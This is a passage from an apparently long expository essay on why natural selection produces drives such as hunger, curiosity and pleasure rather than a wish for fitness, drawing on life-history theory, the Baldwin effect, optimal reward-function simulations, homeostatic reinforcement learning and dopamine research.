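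The calculation implies a rate of time discounting, but only for births. Our bird has an even chance of living another year and her population grows by a quarter each year, so a daughter next year is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of a daughter now. For a woman with a 1% yearly risk of death, in a population that grows by 1% a year, a birth one year away counts for about 98% of a birth today, and a birth twenty years away for about two thirds. The equation doesn't show whether people discount food or money at a similar rate, because that depends on how their brains work.

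### Help after the last birth

On Hamilton's 1966 measure, selection has no effect on a woman's survival after menopause, since she will have no more children. Inclusive fitness also counts the help she gives relatives. *The importance of elders* (Davison and Gurven, 2022) extended Hamilton's measure to include this help by modelling groups that pool food and share it according to need. Extra food raises the fertility and survival of everyone in the group. The model multiplies this benefit by the giver's average relatedness to the group and by the chance that members cooperate.

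In their results, a hunter-gatherer woman of 40 has only 8% of her contribution through births ahead of her, but 45% of her contribution through food. At 50, she still has 24% of her food contribution ahead of her. A chimpanzee can feed itself by age five and never produces much more than it needs. Even if chimpanzees shared food as people do, only 7% of their contribution through food would remain at 40, and 2% at 50.

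The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. If everyone in the group is as closely related as full siblings and cooperation never fails, the food that a woman provides between 50 and 80 is worth about three to five additional children of her own. With a relatedness of 0.2 and cooperation half the time, it is worth 0.7 to 0.8 of a child. The lower relatedness is more realistic, since Davison and Gurven cite a figure close to 0.2 for food-sharing groups among two foraging peoples, the Mbendjele BaYaka and the Agta. These are estimates of what sharing could contribute, not counts of the resulting grandchildren. The main estimates also leave out childcare, teaching and settling quarrels, so they may be too low.

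### A lineage that climbs log fitness

Selection can act on such scores without anyone calculating them. In Grimmer's equation, the average genotype of an asexual lineage moves up the slope of log fitness, and the derivation shows where each part of that movement comes from.

Suppose the genotype is a single continuous number, and the population forms a narrow bell curve around its average. Reproduction multiplies the height of the curve at each point by the fitness of that genotype. If fitness increases with the number, the result is a bell curve with a slightly higher average, and the increase equals the variance times the slope of log fitness. With an average of 10, a variance of 0.04 and a slope of 0.5, the new average is 10.02. Mutation then widens the curve without changing its average.

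After many generations the curve would be too wide for this calculation, so Grimmer follows one lineage, a narrower sub-population picked at random in each generation. Its average may differ from the larger population's, which produces the noise term. This noise is separate from the changes in environment that alter the slope from one generation to the next. Combining many such lineages, each weighted by its fitness, gives back the whole population.

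With sexual reproduction, members of different sub-populations would mate, so we could no longer follow the sub-populations separately and add them up. Discrete gene variants have no slope between them, although a trait that depends on very many variants with small effects behaves almost continuously. If a population is widely spread, log fitness may bend sharply or have two peaks within its range of genotypes, and then the slope at the average doesn't predict where the population goes. The sub-populations must also not affect each other's fitness, a condition that the toxin-making bacteria don't meet.

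### Learning under threat of death

Grimmer then asks what the fitness function looks like for an animal that learns, and proposes a simple model of childhood. A young bird has to identify *N* predators, one after another. Each failure carries a chance ε of immediate death, and the birds that survive all *N* tasks get a single opportunity to breed. A bird's genes determine the initial connections in its brain and the rule by which those connections change. If *f*ₙ is its chance of failing task *n*, its chance of surviving that task is 1 − ε*f*ₙ, and

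$\log F = \sum_n \log(1 - \varepsilon f_n)$.

Log fitness is therefore the sum of the bird's log survival probabilities throughout its learning. If a bird meets four predators and ε = 0.1, a fast learner's chances of failure might be 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a slow learner's 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The two begin and end equally competent, so a test at the end would not distinguish them, but the fast learner has a 91% chance of surviving childhood and the slow learner 86%. MAML++, a machine learning method for training networks to learn new tasks quickly, uses the same kind of sum, while the earlier MAML method scores only the performance at the end.

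The formula assumes that every failure is equally dangerous. If parents protected their young for the first few tasks, failures on those tasks would not reduce fitness. The formula also assumes that all survivors have the same number of young; otherwise log fitness would need another term for reproduction. Finally, it assumes that birds breed only once. If they can breed after every task and ε is small, Grimmer finds that a failure counts in proportion to 1 − *n*/*N*, the fraction of life still ahead. A failure halfway through life then counts half as much as one at the start, which reproduces Hamilton's result in a model of learning.

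A less obvious assumption is that after each attack the bird's brain learns from the correct answer, and learns the same thing whatever it guessed. In trial and error, by contrast, a lucky guess early on changes what the animal knows later, so its failures are correlated and the chance of surviving all the tasks is not exactly the product of the separate chances. The difference is slight if each failure carries little danger, but it may be large if failures are often fatal.

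The slope of log fitness has one part for the brain's initial connections and another for its learning rule, so selection can improve either. For example, birds might evolve to detect edges from birth but still have to learn which predators live nearby. Neither improvement requires the bird to represent the sum. Grimmer's remark that a learning process need not have an objective applies to the bird's brain, but the lineage's objective in this model is log fitness.

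### The Baldwin effect

A behaviour that each generation had to learn can later become innate, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Animals that learn a useful behaviour survive, and selection can then favour those that need to learn less of it.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a deliberately extreme case. Each of 1,000 animals has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million patterns of connections is of any use. A separate gene controls each connection. Variant 1 sets it correctly, variant 0 sets it wrongly, and variant ? leaves a switch for the animal to set by learning. At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1s, a quarter are 0s and half are ?s. Each animal tries up to 1,000 random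 combinations of its switches, and stops if it finds the good pattern. An animal born with the pattern has fitness 20, and one that never finds it has fitness 1. One that finds it on guess *g* has fitness

$1 + 19\,(1 - g/1000)$.

Without learning, an animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. With learning, an animal with 15 correct genes and five ?s has a 1 in 32 chance on each guess, so it needs about 32 guesses on average and has a fitness of about 19.4. Among the first thousand animals, only about three have no 0s, but those that find the pattern leave many more offspring than the rest. In the simulation, the 0s disappeared and the 1s became more common. Many ?s remained, because an animal that can learn the last few connections quickly is almost as fit as one born with them.

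Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning, and argued that mating would break up the good pattern whenever it arose. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument was wrong. An animal with the good pattern leaves, on average, slightly more than one offspring that shares it, so the pattern can spread once it appears. In the paper's simulations without learning, the pattern took over the population in 14 of 100 runs, although the task was easier because half of the genes started out correct instead of a quarter.

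Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, made a different criticism, that the original result showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, whereas the Baldwin effect also requires the ?s to disappear. They reran the simulation from the original starting frequencies until every animal was genetically identical or the fully innate pattern had become impossible. With learning, all 20 connections became innate in about 17% of runs. Without learning, they estimated a chance of about one in ten million by extrapolating from easier starting conditions. This is much better evidence that learning can help a behaviour become innate, at least in the model. Santos and colleagues found no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in real animals.

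Learning that is too easy makes it harder for the pattern to become innate. Fontanari and Santos found that the best limit for making it innate was around 250 guesses, because with 1,000 guesses an animal gains too little from being born with the pattern. But when they let the limit evolve, selection favoured animals with higher limits. Under the fitness formula, an animal scores higher if it has guesses left over, even if this makes the whole population less likely to reach the maximum fitness of 20.

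### A criterion and a learning signal

The animals in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation have to recognise the good pattern when they find it, or they would go on guessing and lose it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Recognising the pattern provides a learning signal, an event in the living animal that changes how its brain works from then on. A reward signal is one kind of learning signal. The fitness formula, by contrast, is a criterion for scoring the animal after it has finished guessing.

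Even in this small model, an animal's fitness is different from the signal it learns from. An animal that finds the pattern on its third guess has a fitness of about 19.9, and one that finds it on its 900th has a fitness of 2.9, but both recognise the same pattern and stop. The program uses the fitness scores to choose parents for the next generation, and the animals don't learn from them.

In a real life, the criterion is even less usable as a learning signal for the brain. The Euler-Lotka score depends on the timing of every birth and on the growth of the whole population. The inclusive part depends on whether relatives survive and have children, which may happen after the helper has died. A brain needs signals that arrive while it can still change, such as a burn or a sweet taste. Selection can favour genes that produce such signals even though the score itself never reaches the brain.

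The difference is clearest when an animal dies. In Grimmer's model, a bird that an alligator kills loses all its future offspring and learns nothing about alligators, while a bird that makes the same mistake but escapes can learn from it without losing any offspring.

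## Why selection produces drives and not a wish for fitness

Some of the events that count toward an animal's fitness happen while it is alive, such as when a bird sees its eggs hatch. Selection could therefore have produced brains in which the birth of offspring is the only reward and the animal learns everything else, including eating, as a means to that end.

Animals instead have drives such as hunger, thirst and fear, which reward or punish events several steps away from any birth. Several researchers have used simulated animals, whose fitness they could count exactly, to find out what kinds of rewards selection favours. The favoured rewards depend on how well the animal learns and how much it can know about its world.

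### Learning with selection as the only feedback

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether an animal could learn anything if natural selection were its only feedback. Even a birth, which the parent lives to see, doesn't show the parent which of its earlier actions led to it.

In their artificial world, an animal inherits two neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the animal senses into a number for how good its situation is, and stays the same for life. The action network picks the animal's moves, and learning adjusts it so that moves that raise the number become more likely. If an evaluation network gives high numbers to standing beside a predator, the animal learns to approach predators and soon dies, so the genes for that network become rarer.

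Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Their evaluation network works as a reward function, so births and deaths are enough to select a usable one. Their result doesn't show how closely the best reward function resembles fitness.

### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made that question precise. Take a learner *A* and hold fixed everything about how it learns, apart from its reward function *r*. Put it in an environment *M*, drawn at random from the range of environments *P* in which such learners live. Its life produces a history *h*, the full record of what it sensed and did, and a fitness function *F* gives each history a score. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner has the highest expected score:

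$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} \; \mathrm{E}_{M \sim P} \; \mathrm{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M \rangle} \, [F(h)]$.

Here *R* is the set of reward functions that the learner's brain could have, and the angle brackets stand for the learner living out its life in *M*. The formula describes two nested searches. The learner searches during its life for behaviour that brings reward in its one environment. Selection (or a researcher's computer) searches across lives for the reward function that makes such learners do well on average.

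One member of *R* is the fitness-based reward function, which translates *F* into rewards as directly as possible. If *F* counts children, it gives a reward of 1 at each birth and nothing otherwise. The optimal function can't have a lower expected score than this one, because the search includes it. The experiments show how far apart the two scores can be.

The first experiment takes place on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions change between lives but not within one. Fitness goes up by one for every step the animal isn't hungry, and a meal relieves hunger for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A life lasts 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between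 −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst.

The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal therefore gains 0.04 per step by not being thirsty, although thirst doesn't appear in the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, the animals avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

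The learning rule explains why a reward for drinking helps. These animals use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it updates the estimate by

$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,]$,

where *s*′ is the next situation, α is the learning rate and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. All estimates start close to zero. Suppose that only being fed brings a reward. The animal's first drink then brings none, and it leads to situations whose estimates are also near zero, so the animal learns nothing from it. The value of water becomes visible only after the animal has eaten, and it then has to spread back from the food through many updates. With the best reward function, the reward improves from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as the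 animal drinks.

The size of the rewards also matters for reasons unrelated to what the animal ought to want. A function that gave a positive reward for being fed and exactly zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that small negative rewards help because they make every action the animal has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, which pushes it to explore.

### Play before there is any food

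The second experiment replaces the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes if the animal opens the box and doesn't eat on the next step. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so an animal cannot add to its fitness during the first half of its life.

Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one for this version gave a hungry animal a reward of −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, which rewards opening boxes for its own sake. The animals played with empty boxes for half their lives and learned the way to them, so they were ready when food appeared at step 10,000. Animals with the best fitness-based reward function only then started learning that boxes were worth opening.

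A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues described the difference in behaviour more fully in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Animals with the best reward function ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. Those with the fitness-based one mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close, which took ten steps on average and was usually slower than walking to the other box. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but animals with those functions didn't stop to eat.

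They also added an experiment in which the gap is much larger. A bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid that has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Unlike the earlier animals, the bird builds a model of its world from experience and plans with it, but in doing so it treats what it senses at the moment as all there is to know.

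The reward function has one part for eating and another for novelty. The novelty reward equals 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after two steps earns a novelty reward of 0.5 before weighting, and repeating it after fifty steps earns 0.98.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
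|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms eats about one in its whole life. It gets stuck because its model predicts more food where it found the first worm, which is the one place the next worm never appears. A bird that moves at random does far better. The best bird gets much more reward for doing something it hasn't done lately than for eating, and it eats hundreds of times more than the bird rewarded only for eating. The best bird's model is just as wrong, but the reward for novelty keeps it moving through the corridors.

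### Why the best reward is not fitness

A reward for fitness alone would be enough if a learner lived long enough in an unchanging world and used a method that was certain to find the best behaviour eventually. Singh and colleagues point out that their animals don't meet these conditions. Those in the grid world die before they finish learning, and the bird in the corridors misrepresents its world in a way that more experience wouldn't correct. The best reward function makes up for such limits, so it depends on the learner as well as the environment. A better learner in the same corridors would have a different optimal reward function, probably one with less weight on novelty.

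Temporary encouragement isn't enough either. Engineers often use "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. Adding them is mathematically equivalent to starting the learner with different estimates, which further experience eventually overwrites. But the box-openers' interest in boxes has to last through 10,000 empty steps, and the bird's interest in novelty has to last its entire life.

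Real animals seem to find exploration rewarding in itself. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no food reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity is as much a part of the inherited reward function as hunger is, and differs from it only in being further removed from reproduction. They argue that children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, and that the interest doesn't die out when no food follows.

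The experiments show that a large gap is possible, but not that it is typical. Singh and colleagues included the novelty term because they expected it to help, and they designed corridors that defeat the bird's planning. Borgstede objects in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* that such simulations give no general results, and that counting meals as fitness is risky because a meal's effect on survival and reproduction varies with the species, the individual and its surroundings.

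Borgstede offers a general formula instead of simulations. It sets the reward value of spending a little more time on an activity equal to the expected effect of that extra time on fitness. If an extra hour of foraging adds 0.02 expected offspring and an extra hour of guarding the nest adds 0.01, the hour of foraging should be twice as rewarding. Food should also be less rewarding to an animal that has just eaten, because eating more would add less to its fitness. The formula is more general than the simulations because it ignores how the animal learns, but that is also its weakness here. It describes what the rewards would be for an animal that already responds to them correctly. The bird in the corridors needs its large reward for novelty because it doesn't respond correctly.

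### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

Singh and colleagues searched through reward functions by computer and kept the best. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, instead let reward functions evolve through births and deaths in a simulated population, with no program ranking the animals or picking the parents. The animals move on a flat surface, gain energy from food, and lose it by moving and by staying alive. An animal with more energy is more likely to have a child at any step and less likely to die, though the risk of death also rises with age.

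A child inherits two numbers from its single parent, with small random changes. One is its reward for eating and the other is its reward for moving, which can be negative, like fatigue. It inherits no skills, so each newborn has to learn to steer from scratch. The first 50 animals had both numbers close to zero. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

In all five runs with the standard settings, the reward for food became positive in nearly all animals, and in most of them it exceeded 4. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that enjoying movement helps a newborn that hasn't yet found any food, even though it later makes the adult waste energy. When the food supply kept shifting from one corner of the world to another, the reward for movement was mostly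 negative in all five runs.

Rewards evolved much less when food was easy to find. In a smaller world with the same amount of food, the reward for eating stayed only slightly above zero, presumably because animals with poor reward functions also survived. If survival is too hard, the population may die out before selection can shape rewards much. When Kanagawa and Doya increased the energy cost of movement by 50%, half of their test runs ended in extinction.

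They also added a second food, either a poor one that provided a fifth of the normal energy or a poisonous one that took energy away. The reward for normal food again became large and positive. The reward for poor food ranged from negative to positive, and in most runs the animals evolved a positive reward for poison, though a smaller one than for normal food.

Some of these odd results may be accidents. Kanagawa and Doya showed that their mutations alone eventually scatter the two rewards towards the extremes, and five runs are too few to tell a useful taste from a harmless one. Selection affects a reward only as far as the reward changes births and deaths. A bad taste can persist if animals survive and reproduce despite it, so we shouldn't assume that every human pleasure once served some purpose.

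### Drives as a correction for poor information

The simulated animals have trouble learning. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) reached a similar conclusion about animals that reason about consequences but have poor information. They asked why people get utility (the economist's measure of how much someone wants something) from food and sex, and not only from successful descendants. They proved that if a person fully understood how the world works, the utility function "maximize the expected number of your descendants" would do strictly better than one that also included food and sex, but drives become useful when the person's understanding is imperfect.

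In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food. It succeeds, by surviving to reproduce, with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. The animal doesn't see these probabilities, and has only an estimate δ of the difference between them. Success is worth 1 to it, and the act of eating is worth *y*, regardless of the consequences. It eats when *y* + δ is above zero. If *y* is zero, the animal eats purely as a means to success. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection favours the *y* for which

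$\mathrm{E}[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0$.

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. If eating is better on average whenever the animal is undecided, a little more appetite would improve its chances.

Food can illustrate one of their examples. Suppose *p* varies evenly between 0 and 1, because some food is safe and some is spoiled or has a jealous owner, and the animal judges *p* perfectly. If it goes without food, *q* is always ⅓, but its impression of *q* is a random number between 0 and 1. With no appetite, it eats when *p* is higher than this impression, and it succeeds 50% of the time. When it estimates that *p* − *q* is zero, the true difference averages ½ − ⅓ = ⅙, so it eats too little. For an estimate of δ, the true difference averages ⅙ + δ/2, which is zero at δ = −⅓. The best appetite is therefore *y* = ⅓, which raises the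 success rate to about 52.5%. An animal that knew the true *q* would succeed 55.6% of the time without any appetite, so appetite makes up for only part of the loss from not knowing *q*.

The strength of a drive needn't match the importance of the activity. Samuelson and Swinkels note that courtship needs no reward of its own if an animal likes sex and knows how to get it. The best strength depends on how badly the animal misjudges the undecided cases. Suppose the true advantage of an action is *a* + *b*δ on average, where *b* measures how much the animal's estimate, δ, reflects the truth. The best drive strength *y* is then *a*/*b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, it is 0.2, and a strong enough belief can outweigh it. With *b* = 0.1, it is 1, and since δ can't be lower than −1, practically no belief can. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. We can put it off for a few seconds,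 but we are unlikely ever to have good evidence that we should stop.

They argue that evolving better beliefs is far harder than adjusting a taste. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection can adjust the liking, however complicated the chemistry connecting carrots with survival is. Evolving innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take vastly more trial and error. An individual can't learn the connection in one lifetime either, because it can't observe enough healthy and unhealthy births. They cite a chance of about 2% that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth, and the economist Arthur Robson's argument that someone who valued only descendants would have too few events to learn from.

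The theory also accounts for some temptations. A person may have good reason to skip a hunting trip, since last week's experience is good evidence of where the animals are. Their experience is a worse guide to whether a steak on the table is worth eating, because famine can follow many years of plenty. Selection can compensate by making food more tempting when it is in sight. A person may then be wise to keep the cashews out of sight in the pantry, but Samuelson and Swinkels hold that this conflict between temptation and judgment would be useful even in the environment where it evolved.

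Samuelson and Swinkels's model doesn't fully explain human motives. The animal in it has an appetite but also wants reproductive success for its own sake, and they say it would do worse without that wish. The model therefore predicts that people have drives and also a wish for descendants that guides their decisions whenever their information is good. People do often want children, but hardly anyone treats food, friendship and comfort as adjustments to a plan for reproduction.

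### Why no wish for fitness evolved

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation executers" rather than fitness maximisers. An adaptation executer does what its inherited mechanisms make it do, and it has those mechanisms because they raised fitness in the ancestral environment. It therefore optimises fitness in the first section's history sense, but not in the planning sense. It can still plan cleverly for other things, such as a meal or revenge. The phrase describes the outcome well, but it doesn't explain why evolution never made fitness one of the things people plan for.

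One explanation is that the genome cannot carry enough information to specify a wish for inclusive fitness. An animal's DNA must somehow specify whatever the animal wants innately. A taste for sugar is easy to specify, because the tongue already has receptors that respond to sugar and the genes need only connect them to a reward signal. Early humans could not learn from anything they saw or felt that they had genes, or how their actions changed the frequency of those genes in later generations. A wish for inclusive fitness would therefore have needed an innate model of genes and how actions affect their spread.

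This is persuasive for innate knowledge, and it agrees with what Samuelson and Swinkels say about vitamin A. But genes don't have to describe everything an animal comes to value. They can make an animal care about something it has yet to learn about, provided that a simple cue reliably picks out the right thing, as happens when a gosling becomes attached to its mother. A wish for fitness would have had to develop in this way, but fitness has no such cue.

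Another explanation is that selection could not favor a desire for inclusive fitness because no ancestor had the concept, so none could want it more than another did. Without such variation, the selection term in the Price equation is zero. Similarly, within a lifetime, a reward signal can't strengthen a thought that nobody has.

The lack of a concept surely explains why people don't wish for inclusive fitness under that description, since Hamilton defined the quantity only in 1964. But it explains less than it seems to, because our ancestors knew what a grandchild was and could count them without Hamilton's formula. The number of surviving grandchildren leaves out nephews and nieces and ignores the timing of births, but it is much closer to fitness than sweetness or comfort is. If the missing concept were the only obstacle, selection should have made the number of surviving grandchildren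 our dominant motive. Many people do look forward to a grandchild or two, but few would be happier with a hundred, and on an ordinary day a good book affects what they do far more than the thought of descendants.

Selection arguably did strengthen the wish for grandchildren to some degree. For it to go further, some people who had the concept would also have had to use it in making plans, carry out those plans, and leave more descendants as a result than neighbours who simply followed their drives. The difference between them also had to be heritable. Any of these conditions could have failed. Working out how today's choices affect the number of one's grandchildren takes time and more foresight than our ancestors may have had. Selection also modifies existing drives, and there may be no mutation that simply increases the desire for grandchildren.

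We can't tell from the grandchildren case which condition failed, but under the two theories in this section, poor information is the most likely cause. As a reward, a grandchild comes decades after most of the actions that led to it, so it would be even less useful for learning than a worm at the end of a corridor. As a goal for planning, it has the problem Samuelson and Swinkels describe. Nobody can say with any confidence whether sharing meat with a neighbour today will mean more grandchildren in thirty years. When an estimate is that unreliable, *b* is small, and selection favours a strong direct liking for company or fairness that overrules the estimate. If this is right, the wish for descendants should influence people most where its consequences are easy to see, such as in feeding a hungry grandchild or helping a daughter choose a husband.

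## Pain, pleasure and bodily needs as signals

Pain, pleasure and needs such as thirst give the brain feedback within seconds or minutes rather than decades. In the ancestral environment, these signals tracked fitness to the extent that being fed, hydrated and uninjured helped people survive and raise children. They track fitness only loosely, partly because the brain can only estimate what the body needs, and partly because the signals that best guide choices don't always accurately reflect how well things are going.

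### Needs as distances from a set point

The body keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and salt concentration within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from it. Each quantity *h*ᵢ has a set point *h*ᵢ\*, and the animal's drive is the distance of its whole internal state *H* from the set points:

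$D(H) = \left( \sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n \right)^{1/m}$.

Drive here is one number for all the animal's needs together, not a separate disposition such as hunger. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces this number:

$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$.

The constants *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises as a shortage grows. Keramati and Gutkin find that the theory fits animal behaviour if *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal that lacks *x* units of water and *y* units of food has a drive of $\sqrt{x^4 + y^4}$.

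| Water missing | Food missing | Drive | Reward for one unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.85 | 0.79 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier animal and much less to a thirsty one. In the last row, a unit of water would give a reward of 4.19, so the animal should drink first. Too much food is punishing. An animal that lacks one unit of food and eats three ends up two units over, and its reward is 1 − 4 = −3.

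Real animals behave roughly this way. Hungry rats press a lever more times for the same food, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove when maximising reward is the same as keeping the body stable. Suppose two animals start with a drive of 4. One goes straight to its set point and gets a reward of 4. The other lets its drive rise to 9 before it returns, and gets −5 and then 9. Both totals are 4. But if a reward one step later counts for only γ = 0.9 as much, the second animal's total falls to −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1. In general, for an animal that ends at its set point,

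$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$.

Because the starting drive is fixed, the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of drives whenever γ is below 1. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the starting and final drives, so nearly dying of thirst along the way would not reduce it. This reason for discounting differs from the one in life-history theory, where a later birth makes up a smaller share of a growing population.

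The equivalence follows from defining reward as a fall in drive, so the proof can't show that brains use this definition. Better evidence comes from behaviour that starts before any need exists. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In one experiment, rats received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A mechanism that reacts only when the body is already cold would not have warmed them. According to the theory, warming up early is rewarding because it prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature later.

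*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to the brain's responses to salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to eating over longer periods.

### Tastes as forecasts

Digestion takes time, so a reward that came only afterwards would be hard to link to the action that led to it. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain instead estimates the benefit of food or water from its taste and smell.

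They cite a 1969 experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that got water in the mouth switched to the yellow key. Those that got it in the stomach never learned to use the key, although the water met their need just as well. In both cases, when the animals stopped working for water depended only on the total amount they had received. They stopped because their need had fallen, but they had to sense the water to learn where to get it.

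Such forecasts can be wrong. Saccharin's taste is rewarding even though it has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus *T* to the reward for each portion. If drive is the square of the shortage and a portion contains *K* units of nutrients, the animal behaves as if its set point were *T*/(2*K*) units higher. With *T* = 8 and *K* = 2, it aims for two units more than its body needs.

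Even a perfect forecast of bodily needs would not predict fitness. As Keramati and Gutkin say, a stable body is only a means to reproduction, and parents sometimes sacrifice it for their young. Their theory also doesn't cover rewards that have no set point, such as companionship or the novelty that kept the simulated bird moving through its corridors.

### Pleasure as a common currency

An animal that is cold, thirsty and tired has to decide what to do first. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure is the common currency in which the brain compares such needs. His evidence included the finding that how pleasant a sensation is depends on the state of the body. Cool water on the hand is pleasant to an overheated person but unpleasant to a chilled one. Similarly, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes food as both more desirable and more enjoyable to a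 hungry animal.

These findings support the proposal, because a common currency would have to respond to needs in this way. But they don't show that pleasure is the scale used for the comparison. The drive formula ranks food against water without a term for pleasure, and hunger could inhibit sexual behaviour through some other scale. Experiments on rats suggest that desire, which usually accompanies pleasure, has a partly separate mechanism.

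### Wanting, liking and learning

In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologist Kent Berridge agreed until his own taste experiments changed his mind, as he and Terry Robinson recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

How much a rat eats is an ambiguous measure of pleasure, because the rat also has to want the food enough to approach it. In Berridge's studies, experimenters instead put a liquid directly into the rat's mouth and recorded its facial expressions. Rats make different expressions for sweet and bitter tastes, and human infants share many of them.

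Changes in dopamine affect eating much more than they affect these expressions. Destroying dopamine pathways or blocking dopamine changes how much rats eat, but *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) concludes that it may not change their facial reactions. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, without reliably changing how much they seem to like it.

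Other interventions do change the expressions. Opioid drugs injected into small brain areas called hedonic hotspots increase a rat's positive reactions to sweetness. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) maps one of these areas at the base of the forebrain.

Berridge distinguishes "wanting", which depends on dopamine, from "liking". This distinction explains addiction better than the idea that dopamine produces pleasure, because repeated drug use seems to increase wanting without increasing liking. If repeated use made the dopamine system more sensitive and dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should be satisfied with smaller doses.

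The facial test may not measure felt pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* (2012) notes that the expressions also occur in rats whose forebrains have been surgically disconnected and in infants born without most of the forebrain, so some of them may be reflexes. Edmund Rolls makes a different objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). In his theory, genes specify a goal, and this one specification makes an animal both work for the goal and feel something on reaching it, which is efficient for evolution. This explains well why wanting and liking normally go together. It doesn't explain the experiments in which one changes and the other stays the same, although drugs and lesions may separate processes that rarely separate in a healthy animal.

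Wanting and liking are both different from the signal that drives learning. Someone can enjoy the hundredth spoonful of a familiar soup and learn nothing from it, because it tasted exactly as expected. Dopamine also seems to be involved in learning, through reward prediction errors. Wanting can also change without new learning. In Berridge's theory, a factor for the body's present state multiplies the learned value of a cue, so hunger immediately makes the smell of bread more attractive. Keramati and Gutkin object that such a factor can't explain why the rats warmed up before the alcohol cooled them, since their bodies were still in a normal state when the cue came.

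### Life without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their lives show what pain signals normally do. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) begins with a boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died in his early teens after jumping off a house roof.

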